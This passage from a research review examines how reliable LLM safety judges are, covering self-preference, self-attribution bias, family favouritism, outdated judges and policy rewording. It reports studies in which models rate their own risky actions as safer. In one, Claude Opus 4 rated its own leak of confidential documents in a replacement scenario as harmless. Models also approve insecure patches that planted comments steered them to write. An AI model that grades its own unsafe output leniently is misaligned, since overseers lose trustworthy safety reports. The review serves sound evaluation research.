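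Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably help. In the maths experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues, reasoning had made most judges choose their own wrong answers less often. Under the control, reasoning raised Qwen 7B's excess on maths from 9.4 to 18.9 points and lowered it on knowledge questions from 10.3 to −4.8 points.

### Twenty models and no clear link with capability

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, many of them newer than Qwen2.5, using only pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each judge then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders. The researchers measured self-preference as how often a judge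 chose its own answer both times, minus how often it chose a pre-selected answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models', and three showed no significant preference. Self-preference ranged from −23 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +31 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat.

Yang, Hu and colleagues measured judging skill by giving each model 100 pairs of answers in which one was clearly better. Across the 20 models, the published figures imply a correlation of 0.17 between this skill and self-preference (95% confidence interval about −0.29 to 0.57). This result gives no reason to expect better judges to favour themselves less, but it doesn't rule out a moderate link.

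Some of the individual figures look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both reasoning models, chose the clearly better answer only 55% and 51% of the time. Those scores probably understate their ability. The test demanded a single-letter verdict, which may not have suited models built to reason first. The figures for Qwen3 235B Thinking, another reasoning model, can't all be right. Its overall self-preference is 12 points, but on the three main types of task, which made up 86% of the requests, one table puts it between 34 and 54 points and another between 47 and 86.

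The baseline also has a weakness. If Claude's answers have a trait that most judges dislike, such as brevity, Claude would appear biased against itself even though it was only judging as the other judges do.

These results partly conflict with those of the control experiment. Llama 3.3 70B favoured other models' answers by 15 points in the study of ties, but under the control it had an excess of 23 points in its own favour on knowledge questions. On AlpacaEval requests, Llama 3.1 8B scored −6 in the study of ties and +7 in the control experiment. Choosing between two equally good answers is a different task from rejecting a bad one, and a judge may behave differently in each. Both studies give reason to doubt that a more capable judge will be impartial, but neither establishes that capability makes favouritism worse.

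### From choosing an answer to labelling it unsafe

Nearly all of this evidence comes from judges choosing between two answers. When a judge labels one output at a time, its labels depend on its general strictness as well as its preferences.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked and scored all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Weak judging could explain some of this, because a judge that ranked at random would lift poor answers towards the middle. But it can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 out of 8 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7, already close to the middle. Doctors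 have not finished reviewing the answers, so Sol may have been right and the other judges wrong.

The scores showed a different pattern from the rankings. On a scale from 0 to 5, judges' scores for their own answers ranged from 0.75 points below the other judges' scores to 0.67 points above them. GPT-5.6 Terra was at the bottom of that range, even though it had ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the others did. Terra seems to mark harshly but still prefer its own work. If it graded itself in a safety test, its harshness could outweigh its favouritism and make it look less safe than it is.

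Self-preference can even disappear when judges give scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The advantage was 0.18 points after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. It fell to 0.003 points when two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores were excluded. Telling a judge that a selection was its own still raised the score, regardless of which model had made it. But lists of story elements have no writing style, so the experiment removed one of the main cues that might trigger favouritism in a real test.

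The closest match to a safety verdict is a yes-or-no check of one output against one criterion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a computer can verify, such as "no commas" or whether a program passes a particular test. For each judge, they divided the share of its own failing outputs that it wrongly passed by the same share for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In safety terms, the ratio compares the shares of unsafe outputs that the judge misses.

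On instruction-following, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and few were clearly above 1. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs on the same task. On programming tests, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. That ratio probably rests on few mistakes about other models' programs, because GPT-5 was right on about 97% of all the verdicts. The programs GPT-5 gets wrong are also likely to be the hardest to check, which is the confound that Roytburg and colleagues identified. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty. Model size had no consistent effect. In the Qwen 3 family, the ratio fell from 2.2 for the 4B model to 0.8 for the 235B model, the opposite of the Qwen2.5 pattern.

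Ratios near the top of the instruction-following range would have a modest effect on most safety scores. If the true unsafe rate is 20%, and a judge misses 10% of other models' unsafe outputs but 15% of its own, favouritism lowers its own reported unsafe rate by one percentage point. Safety verdicts may be more vulnerable than this suggests, because safety criteria are less clear-cut than instruction-following criteria. On medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that describe a fault, as "unsafe" does, than on criteria that describe a merit.

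A judge can also be lenient for a reason other than favouritism or weak judging. It may apply the standard it learned in training instead of the tester's rule, and that standard also shapes what it is willing to write. A model may therefore give advice on safer drug injection that the rule forbids, and then label it safe. The control designed by Roytburg and colleagues would not detect this, because the model would be just as lenient with another model's advice, but the model's self-graded unsafe rate would still be too low.

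## Do models rate their own risky actions as safer?

A tester who wants a model to judge its own output can paste the output into a new conversation, or ask "how risky was that?" straight after the model has produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often rate the same output more favourably in the second case, an effect they call *self-attribution bias*.

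### The same action in different places

A conversation with a chat model consists of turns, some written by the user and some by the model. Khullar and colleagues compared three ways of asking for a rating:

- In a *fresh context*, the action appears in the user's turn of a new conversation. This is the baseline.
- In the *previous-turn* format, the action appears in one of the model's own turns, and the user then asks for a rating.
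- In the *same-turn* format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

The bias for an action i is the difference between two ratings of it:

Δ(i) = r_self(i) − r_base(i)

Here r_base is the rating in a fresh context and r_self is the rating in one of the other formats. If a model rates the risk of an action at 8 out of 10 in a fresh context and at 5 when the action appears in its own earlier turn, Δ is −3.

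The judge reads the same text both times, so differences in quality or style can't explain such a gap. Most self-preference experiments lack this safeguard because they ask a judge to compare different answers.

The wording of the request could still affect the ratings, since a follow-up question might lead the judge to answer more mildly. Khullar and colleagues tried several wordings of the baseline request, which made little difference. They also put other models' outputs into the judge's earlier turn. If the follow-up question alone made the judge more lenient, ratings of those outputs should have improved as much as ratings of the judge's own, but they usually improved far less.

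### What the models did and rated

In the test of code correctness, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, and rated the patches from 0 to 10. The projects' own tests determined whether each patch worked. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.

To test code risk, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and steered the model towards insecure code, such as database queries that an attacker could hijack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comments, then asked how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.

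The computer-use tests included 200 ready-made scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. In another set, an AI assistant at a simulated company faced replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The paper reports 10 models but names 11. They come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the newest are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025.

### How far the ratings moved

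On code correctness, the AUROC (here the chance that a working patch outscores a faulty one) was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It fell because ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so a tester could not fully compensate by moving the threshold. These figures come from one case, apparently GPT-5 rating its own patches, so the drop could be larger or smaller in other cases.

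In one code-risk setting, self-attribution made a judge five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Every patch in this test was insecure, so the approval rate is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge missed. A fivefold increase in that share changes a safety score more when the judge already missed many unsafe outputs. If a subject's true unsafe rate is 20% and the judge raises no false alarms, an increase in the missed share from 2% to 10% lowers the reported unsafe rate from 19.6% to 18%, while an increase from 10% to 50% lowers it from 18% to 10%.

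The computer-use tests produced some extreme reversals. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

In an earlier workshop version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), models rated the risk of 65 high-risk scenarios at an average of 82 out of 100 in a fresh context and about 61 when the action appeared in their previous turn. The drop was smaller in the same-turn format, at 15.6 points. The abstract describes an action as "20% less risky", but a drop of about 20 points from 82 is a reduction of about 25%.

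Two features of the computer-use tests make these drops harder to interpret. In the baseline, the model rated an action it might take, while in the other formats it rated one it had supposedly already taken, so the timing changed along with the apparent author. Khullar and colleagues also left out cases in which a model denied taking the harmful action or substituted a safer one. Those models might have given the action the highest risk ratings, so leaving them out could exaggerate the bias.

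The bias is only a tendency. In the workshop version, models rated their own answers to open-ended science questions as more correct 34% of the time, less correct 16% of the time, and equally correct the other 50%.

### Telling a model that it wrote the text

Khullar and colleagues found that a model's ratings of insecure patches changed much more when the patch sat in the model's own turn than when only the stated author changed. To test the effect of the stated author, they showed the patches in a fresh context with prompts that named the judge as the author, named another model, or named no author. A model's average ratings under these prompts usually stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale.

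Chae and colleagues found a clearer effect of labels when they had newer judges score selections of story elements. All ten judges gave higher scores to a selection labelled "your own selection" than to one labelled "another language model", by an average of 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale. The effect was weaker when they repeated the experiment with research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

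Anthropic runs a similar check because it uses Claude models to grade transcripts of other Claude models. It gives the grader a transcript containing unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading the user, and says that either Claude or another company's model produced it. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, was more lenient when told that Claude produced the transcript, but only by 0.1 points out of 10.

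The table puts these shifts on a common footing by dividing each by the range of its scale.

| Source | What changed | Average shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | stated author of insecure code | usually under 0.5 | under 5% |
| Chae and colleagues | stated author of story elements | 0.43 | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues | stated author of research proposals | 0.20 | 2% |
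| Anthropic | stated author of agent transcripts | 0.1 | 1% |
| *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* | place of the action in the conversation | 20.4 | 20% |

The table is only a rough guide because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that labels matter less than position. Chae and colleagues' result therefore conflicts less with Khullar and colleagues' result than it first appears.

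However, the label "another language model" lowered the scores given by six of the eight judges that made meaningful distinctions between selections, compared with no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed no reliable drop. A tester who wants a neutral rating should therefore not mention the author in the prompt.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a large effect of position in a different task. Tsui planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportional loss when the mistake is in the model's reply:

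blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

On average, 14 open models without a reasoning mode were 64.5% less likely to correct a mistake in their own reply than one in the user's message. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of mistakes in the user's message would correct only 28% in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank this blind spot by 89%, so the models could often correct the mistake but did not start checking. A judge is explicitly asked to check, so the loss in a safety test is probably smaller.

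### Why tests on other models' outputs miss the bias

Khullar and colleagues had each model rate its own code and every other model's, first in a fresh context and then in the previous-turn format. Ratings were more favourable in the previous-turn format mainly when a model rated its own code. The researchers infer that models recognise their own outputs in some way, though the experiment does not identify the cue.

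This creates a problem for anyone who checks a judge before using it, because testers usually use a fixed set of labelled outputs, mostly written by other models. A judge could do well on that set in the previous-turn format and then miss many more unsafe outputs when it grades its own. On code correctness, the judge's AUROC for another model's patches was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. For its own patches, it was 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

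That comparison may involve a change of judge. According to the figure's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, but according to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in both cases. The experiment with every pairing of judge and author is stronger evidence because it compares ratings given by the same judge.

The bias sometimes persists when models rate other models' outputs. Risk ratings still fell in the ready-made computer-use scenarios, even though none of the judges had chosen the actions in them.

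### Differences between models

Every model showed the bias in at least some settings. Khullar and colleagues report that smaller and open-weight models tended to shift more, but their data do not show a clear trend with capability.

The paper's only ranking of the models covers ratings of how harmful essays were, and it is unclear which end of the ranking shows more bias. Claude 3.5 Haiku is at one end with a shift of +0.74 points, and Gemma 3 27B is at the other with −2.42. In the caption, positive numbers mean more bias. But elsewhere the paper defines the shift as the self-attributed rating minus the baseline, so a negative number would mean that the model rated an essay as less harmful when the essay was attributed to it. Reading negative numbers as more bias fits better with the paper's statement that models were generally more lenient with essays attributed to them.

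There is no orderly trend under either reading. The shift was −0.65 for GPT-5, −0.15 for the smaller GPT-5 mini and −1.27 for the smallest, GPT-5 nano. Every judge also rated the same essays rather than its own, so the ranking is only weak evidence about self-grading.

Anthropic's label tests are no clearer. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports measurable favouritism in the small Haiku 4.5 and less than 0.2 points out of 10 in the larger Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But the bias does not always fade as models improve, since the later and more capable Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. The transcripts in the Mythos Preview test came from a different, weaker model, so that test could not detect extra leniency towards a judge's own work.

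Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. The bias weakened in some cases, perhaps because the exchange had become less like a model rating something it had just produced.

### What a fresh context can fix

When a model grades its own output, the tester can copy that output, with any background the judge needs, into the user's turn of a new conversation, so that it doesn't appear in the model's own turn. Asking for the grade in a follow-up question is simpler, and can take less computation because the computer reuses its earlier processing of the conversation, but it exposes the score to self-attribution bias. If the bias is stronger in one model than in another, it also distorts the comparison between them.

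A fresh context seems to have removed most of the problem for GPT-5. Its ratings of its own faulty patches were then close to the ratings Claude Sonnet 4 gave them.

A more direct test of the remedy was inconclusive. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code and writing, each containing five planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session found 27.1% of the errors, compared with 28.3% for reviews in the original session. Fresh reviews raised fewer false alarms, but their F1 score of 28.6% was not significantly better than the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. An earlier version of the paper had reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, which disappeared after Song excluded a run with unverifiable records and averaged the remaining runs. The model had not made the planted errors itself, so the test may have missed the leniency that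 Khullar and colleagues found towards a model's own mistakes.

Even if a fresh context removed all self-attribution bias, self-graded scores would still depend on each model's skill as a judge and the standard it applies. Gao's four judges disagreed widely about the same stored responses, although none was rating something it had just written.

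## Does using the same judge for every model make the comparison fair?

With a fixed judge, a model's safety score no longer depends on how accurately or leniently that model grades itself. But the judge's error rates can still differ from model to model because each model writes differently. For example, some of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested would overrate the safety of a model that apologises a lot.

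A comparison is fair only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Testers assume this when they check a judge against human labels once and then use it on other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines this practice for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Even moderate differences in the judge's error rates from model to model distorted the estimates for single models, and they distorted comparisons between models more. One likely reason is that two scores can be wrong in opposite directions, and subtracting one from the other then adds their errors together.

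### The same detector with different error rates

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a detector that flags an AI agent's replies by comparing their text. At the chosen threshold, it flagged none of the 192 calibration replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. When the researchers changed the request templates and source formats and collected new harmless replies, the detector flagged 15 of 192 from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%). If the same detector had been the judge in a safety test, Sol would have looked more than four times as unsafe as Luna, even though both models' replies were harmless.

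Style still affects a language model used as a judge, though it may be less easily misled than a similarity detector because it responds to meaning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a judge that scores critiques of arguments from 0 to 1. Before extra training, it scored 29% of the worthless model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of equally worthless ones written by people. The difference may be due to the models' fluent, confident prose. It may also be because other AI judges had filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset, leaving more of the kind that judges overrate.

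The source of a text can also make its faults harder to find. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of seven judges on six benchmarks, found that the difficulty of judging equally subtle faults varied by up to 40 percentage points depending on how the text was generated. It therefore advises against comparing a judge's accuracy across different sources of text.

### Four safety judges on four models

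The most direct evidence about safety judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B, both as plain requests and with several kinds of attack. The HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge then judged the responses.

People then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. One passage in the paper gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642.

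To compare the judges, the researchers selected 2,746 of these responses so that half of those from each combination of subject and attack were harmful, which means random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama's responses and 58% of the larger Gemma's. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much in the cases the paper shows. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks, where 0.5 is chance.

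These figures greatly understate the judges' accuracy on a full set of outputs. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed most plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong. It also removed any harmful responses that StrongREJECT had missed, so we can't tell how many of those the other judges would have caught. Only 1,437 (22%) of the labelled responses were harmful, so most of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

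The filter also complicates the comparison between Llama and Gemma, since StrongREJECT may have let through harder cases from one model than from the other. The sample is fairly small too. The balanced set averages about 137 responses per combination of subject and attack, so the 13-point gap would be only about twice its standard error.

Still, the judge's errors on ambiguous responses can decide a close comparison. Suppose one in ten of each subject's responses is ambiguous, and the judge's rate of wrongly flagging these is 13 percentage points higher for one subject than for the other. Even if the judge made no other mistakes, this would shift the difference between their reported unsafe rates by 1.3 points, which is more than the one-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on Claude.ai.

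Agreement among the judges was not a reliable sign that they were right. The agreement score is 1 when all judges give the same label and 0 when they split evenly. On several kinds of request the score was close to 1, yet the judges consistently contradicted the human labels. The judges also tended to fail on the same responses. For at least three of the four judges, accuracy fell from over 50% to 30% or less on responses that the other three all got wrong.

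Some of those shared failures may be mistakes in the human labels. The researchers reviewed 90 assignments from outside labellers and agreed with 95% of them, so a few per cent of the labels may be wrong. Wrong labels would be concentrated among the responses where every judge disagreed with the human labeller.

Judges of ordinary chat answers also share errors, or at least preferences that people don't have. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an analysis in which twelve judges and a human voter chose between pairs of answers. When all twelve judges agreed, the voter chose the same answer only 60.6% of the time. The judges weren't necessarily wrong in the other 39.4% of cases, because people's tastes differ.

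### When the models outgrow the judge

A tester who wants comparable scores over several years may keep the same judge while the models being tested improve. Researchers were still using the HarmBench classifier in 2026, for example, although it is based on a model from 2023. An old judge may not be capable enough to detect the harm in a newer model's code or technical instructions.

Suppose two models each have a true unsafe rate of 10%, and the judge catches 90% of the older model's unsafe outputs but only 60% of the newer one's. With no false alarms, the reported rates would be 9% and 6%. The newer model would look a third safer only because its unsafe outputs were harder to recognise.

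In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar kind of ageing on questions with known answers. They sorted nine models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger group. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard maths problems on one attempt, and the newer models solved 42% to 50%. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one.

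The researchers trained three models as judges, using three training methods for each. All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on newer answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

But retraining didn't make the judges equally accurate on the newer and older models' answers. The table shows the difference, newer minus older, for one training method, direct preference optimization, in which the judge learns from pairs of good and bad verdicts.

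| Judge | Trained on older answers | Trained on newer answers | Trained on older, then newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | +2.0 | −0.4 |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2 | +3.4 | −0.8 |

Judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models, and vice versa. A developer that updates its judge and re-scores every model may therefore reverse the gap instead of closing it. Training on both sets of answers in turn left the smallest gap for two of the three judges.

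The judges' unfamiliarity with newer models' answers probably explains at least part of the drop in the first column. If newer models' mistakes were simply harder to spot, judges trained on newer answers should also have done worse on them, but the pattern reversed.

The judges' accuracy dropped even more with new questions than with new models. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new answers to both questions from its training and unseen questions. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. Testers often replace their prompts as models improve, so an old trained classifier may have to handle unfamiliar prompts as well as unfamiliar answers.

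This test used maths problems, and results were similar on a broad set of knowledge questions. The judges were fairly small. No published study seems to have used one safety judge on several generations of models and checked it against human labels each time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge than the larger ones'. A more capable model may refuse or comply more clearly, which would make its ordinary responses easier to label. An outdated judge is probably most dangerous where recognising harm takes expertise, as in biology or computer security. Human labels can correct for a weak judge, but Dorner and colleagues showed that using the judge saves little human labelling when it is no more accurate than the models it judges.

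### When the judge is related to one of the models

In many comparisons between companies' models, one of those companies also made the judge. The judge may favour that company's other models even if it never scores its own outputs.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested this with nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Each model answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers for qualities such as completeness and correctness. Three trained people scored every answer too. The researchers used a regression to separate favouritism from quality. In simplified form, it is

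judge's score = δ + β × (human score) + γ × (own answer) + λ × (relative's answer) + error

Each of the last two variables in brackets is 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise. The terms δ and β allow for a judge that is stricter than people or less sensitive to quality. The family bias, λ, is how much higher the judge scores an answer from a model related to it than an answer from an unrelated model that people rated equally good.

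The GPT and Claude judges gave related models higher scores than the human ratings justified, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The results were similar after the researchers controlled for length, removed the weakest models, or replaced the human scores with those of unrelated AI judges. The effects were small, but the models' scores were also close together, with most averages between 0.90 and 1.00. The judges' bias towards their own answers was about 0.02, similar to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

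The study left out potentially harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether judges favor related models' unsafe outputs just as much. Its method also assumes that judges and people otherwise have the same preferences, such as for long answers. If judges prefer a style that people don't, and models related to the judge share that style, the regression will count this preference as family bias.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how easily quality can be mistaken for favouritism. Judges from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and none of them judged its own answers. The obvious test is whether a Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than it supports other families' answers. But Qwen's answers were the strongest, so all four judges tended to support them. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the family of the answers the same and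 changed the judge:

family preference = (support from the same family's judge) − (average support from the other three judges)

"Support" here means the share of comparisons the family's answers win, counting each tie as half a win. The table gives both measures, rounded to whole percentage points.

| Family | Obvious measure | Support from its own family's judge | Support from other judges | Corrected preference |
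|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | +16 | 62% | 54% | +8 |
| Llama 3.1 | +6 | 54% | 51% | +3 |
| Gemma 2 | +6 | 54% | 46% | +8 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 42% | +8 |

Qwen appears heavily biased and Yi appears impartial on the uncorrected measure, but the corrected measure shows about the same preference in both. The four corrected figures range from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Human labels for 248 of the pairs showed no sign that better answers explained the preference.

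The judges in this experiment were poor, though. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 55.4% of their verdicts, and together they matched the human consensus only 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common label. Better judges might show more or less family preference.

Familiarity may partly explain why judges favour related models. On average, a judge gave each token in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave tokens in other answers. Allowing for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. Judges can favour unrelated models too. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated Meta's Llama 3 405B comparatively highly, and several judges often preferred OpenAI's o3. A judge from an outside company is therefore not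 guaranteed to be neutral.

A judge model's character, meaning the dispositions and values that developers instil through training, can affect its scores. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different characters score the same stories. The judge's character shifted the scores for identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories from models that shared their character or family.

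If safety judges behave in the same way, a fixed judge's values affect how strict the test is for every model. That matters less for a comparison than favouritism does, as long as those values affect each model's scores equally. But a judge that marks down any discussion of drugs would penalise a model that offers advice on safer use more than one that refuses outright.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well models understand and respond to risks in robotics, allows a rough check of family preference in much newer models. GPT-5 was the original judge, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored the same responses from five models. The table shows accuracy on Snapshot, one of the benchmark's two sets of tasks. Higher scores are better.

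| Subject | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B | 52.2% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3% | 49.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 37.3% | 36.4% | 38.1% |

The Gemini judge scored the Gemini model 1.5 points higher than the GPT-5 judge did, a larger increase than for any other model. The Claude judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest of its three scores, but it was the strictest judge of every other model too. After adjustment for each judge's average strictness, the judges' preference for their own developer's model ranged from −0.4 to +1.3 points across the two sets of tasks, which is small enough that it could be noise.

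Family preference is mainly a problem in comparisons between different developers' models. When a developer compares two of its own models, a judge from the same family may inflate both scores by a similar amount, and most of the effect would then cancel out. In *Play Favorites*, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of both older Claude models.

### When rankings survive the judge's mistakes

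The best argument for a fixed judge is that it removes a large source of error with almost no extra effort. In Gao's test, changing only the judge moved the reported unsafe rate from 3% to 53%. If the same judge scores two subjects, it can't create a gap that large between them unless its error rates on the two differ enormously. A fixed judge is also easier to check, because a tester only has to examine how one judge behaves on each subject.

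Another defence of using the same judge is that many readers only want to know which model is safer, and a judge can report inaccurate rates and still rank the models correctly. In *EmbodiSafety*, no model's score moved by more than 1.5 points when the judge changed. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the models in the same order as GPT-5 on both sets of tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on one set, and on the other it reordered only three models that GPT-5 had scored within 1.9 points of one another. The judges had reference answers and fixed criteria, which probably limited their disagreement.

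Research on other kinds of ranking partly supports this defence. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites Brocai and Becker (2026), who found that judges of text disagree mostly about pairs of similar quality, which limits the effect on rankings. Mistakes that are equally likely on every model's outputs also tend to even out over a large test. But the paper also cites Gera and colleagues (2025), who compared 48 judge set-ups and found that judges that are good at individual verdicts are not necessarily good at ranking models. A judge that is usually right can still rank models wrongly if its few mistakes mostly favour one model.

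Whether a shared judge ranks two models correctly depends on the size of the true gap between them compared with the difference in the judge's errors on each. In the earlier example, the reported rates were 22% for model A and 17.75% for the safer model B, and the true rates were 20% and 15%. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 10% on B's outputs instead of 5%, B's reported rate would also be 22%, and B would no longer look safer than A. If B's true rate were 5%, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, its reported rate would be 14%. The order would be right, but the reported gap would be 8 points instead of 15.

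A fixed judge is most trustworthy when the models differ greatly in safety and write in similar ways, and the judge only has to answer a narrow question, such as whether a model refused. Its comparisons are least reliable when the scores are close and one model is much newer than the judge, has an unusual style, or comes from the judge's developer, especially if unsafe outputs are rare.

*EmbodiSafety* compared three judges and found that its scores were stable, but without human labels it can't rule out a bias that all three share.

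*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a case in which correcting for a judge's mistakes completely changed the ranking of attacks. The same problem applies to comparisons of models. The researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. The attack with the highest reported success rate then had the lowest corrected rate. It had made many attempts at each request, which gave the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

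## Which study designs separate the judge's effect from the subject's?

A tester can separate the judge's effect from the subject's only by changing the judge while keeping the outputs fixed, or by changing the subject while keeping the judge fixed. Self-grading does neither, because the judge and the subject always change together.

### What counts as the same judge?

Two tests use the same judge only if the judge's model version, prompt, rubric, threshold and sampling settings are identical in both.

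In Zhang's experiment with 12 judge prompts, one subject's score moved by 24 points even though the definition of harm stayed the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded the safety policy itself without changing its meaning. Four small judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, read the policy and labelled records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. One reworded version had different sentence structures, another replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", and another moved all the exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that each version kept the original meaning.

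Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so Weng and colleagues also ran the original prompt three times and subtracted that noise:

excess flip rate = (share of verdicts that change after rewording) − (share that change on a plain rerun)

Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that come from rerunning the judge. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four judges. A reported unsafe rate would usually change by less, since switches from safe to unsafe partly offset switches from unsafe to safe. The sample also included unusually many hard cases. In one of its two datasets, people label half of the chosen records differently under strict and lenient standards, compared with about a tenth of the full dataset.

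When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as they should. This policy change moved more than three times as many verdicts as cosmetic changes did, so the results don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". They also tested a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that rewording changed its verdicts no more often than a rerun did.

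Adding rules to a policy can also change how a judge applies the existing ones. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on a single rule with verdicts on a longer list that included it. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only a rule against regulated advice, but none when given the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains the same rule. When verdicts differed, the one based on the longer list was almost always more lenient, and differences became more common as the list grew. A developer that adds rules to its policy may therefore record fewer violations of the old rules, even if the models being judged behave as before.

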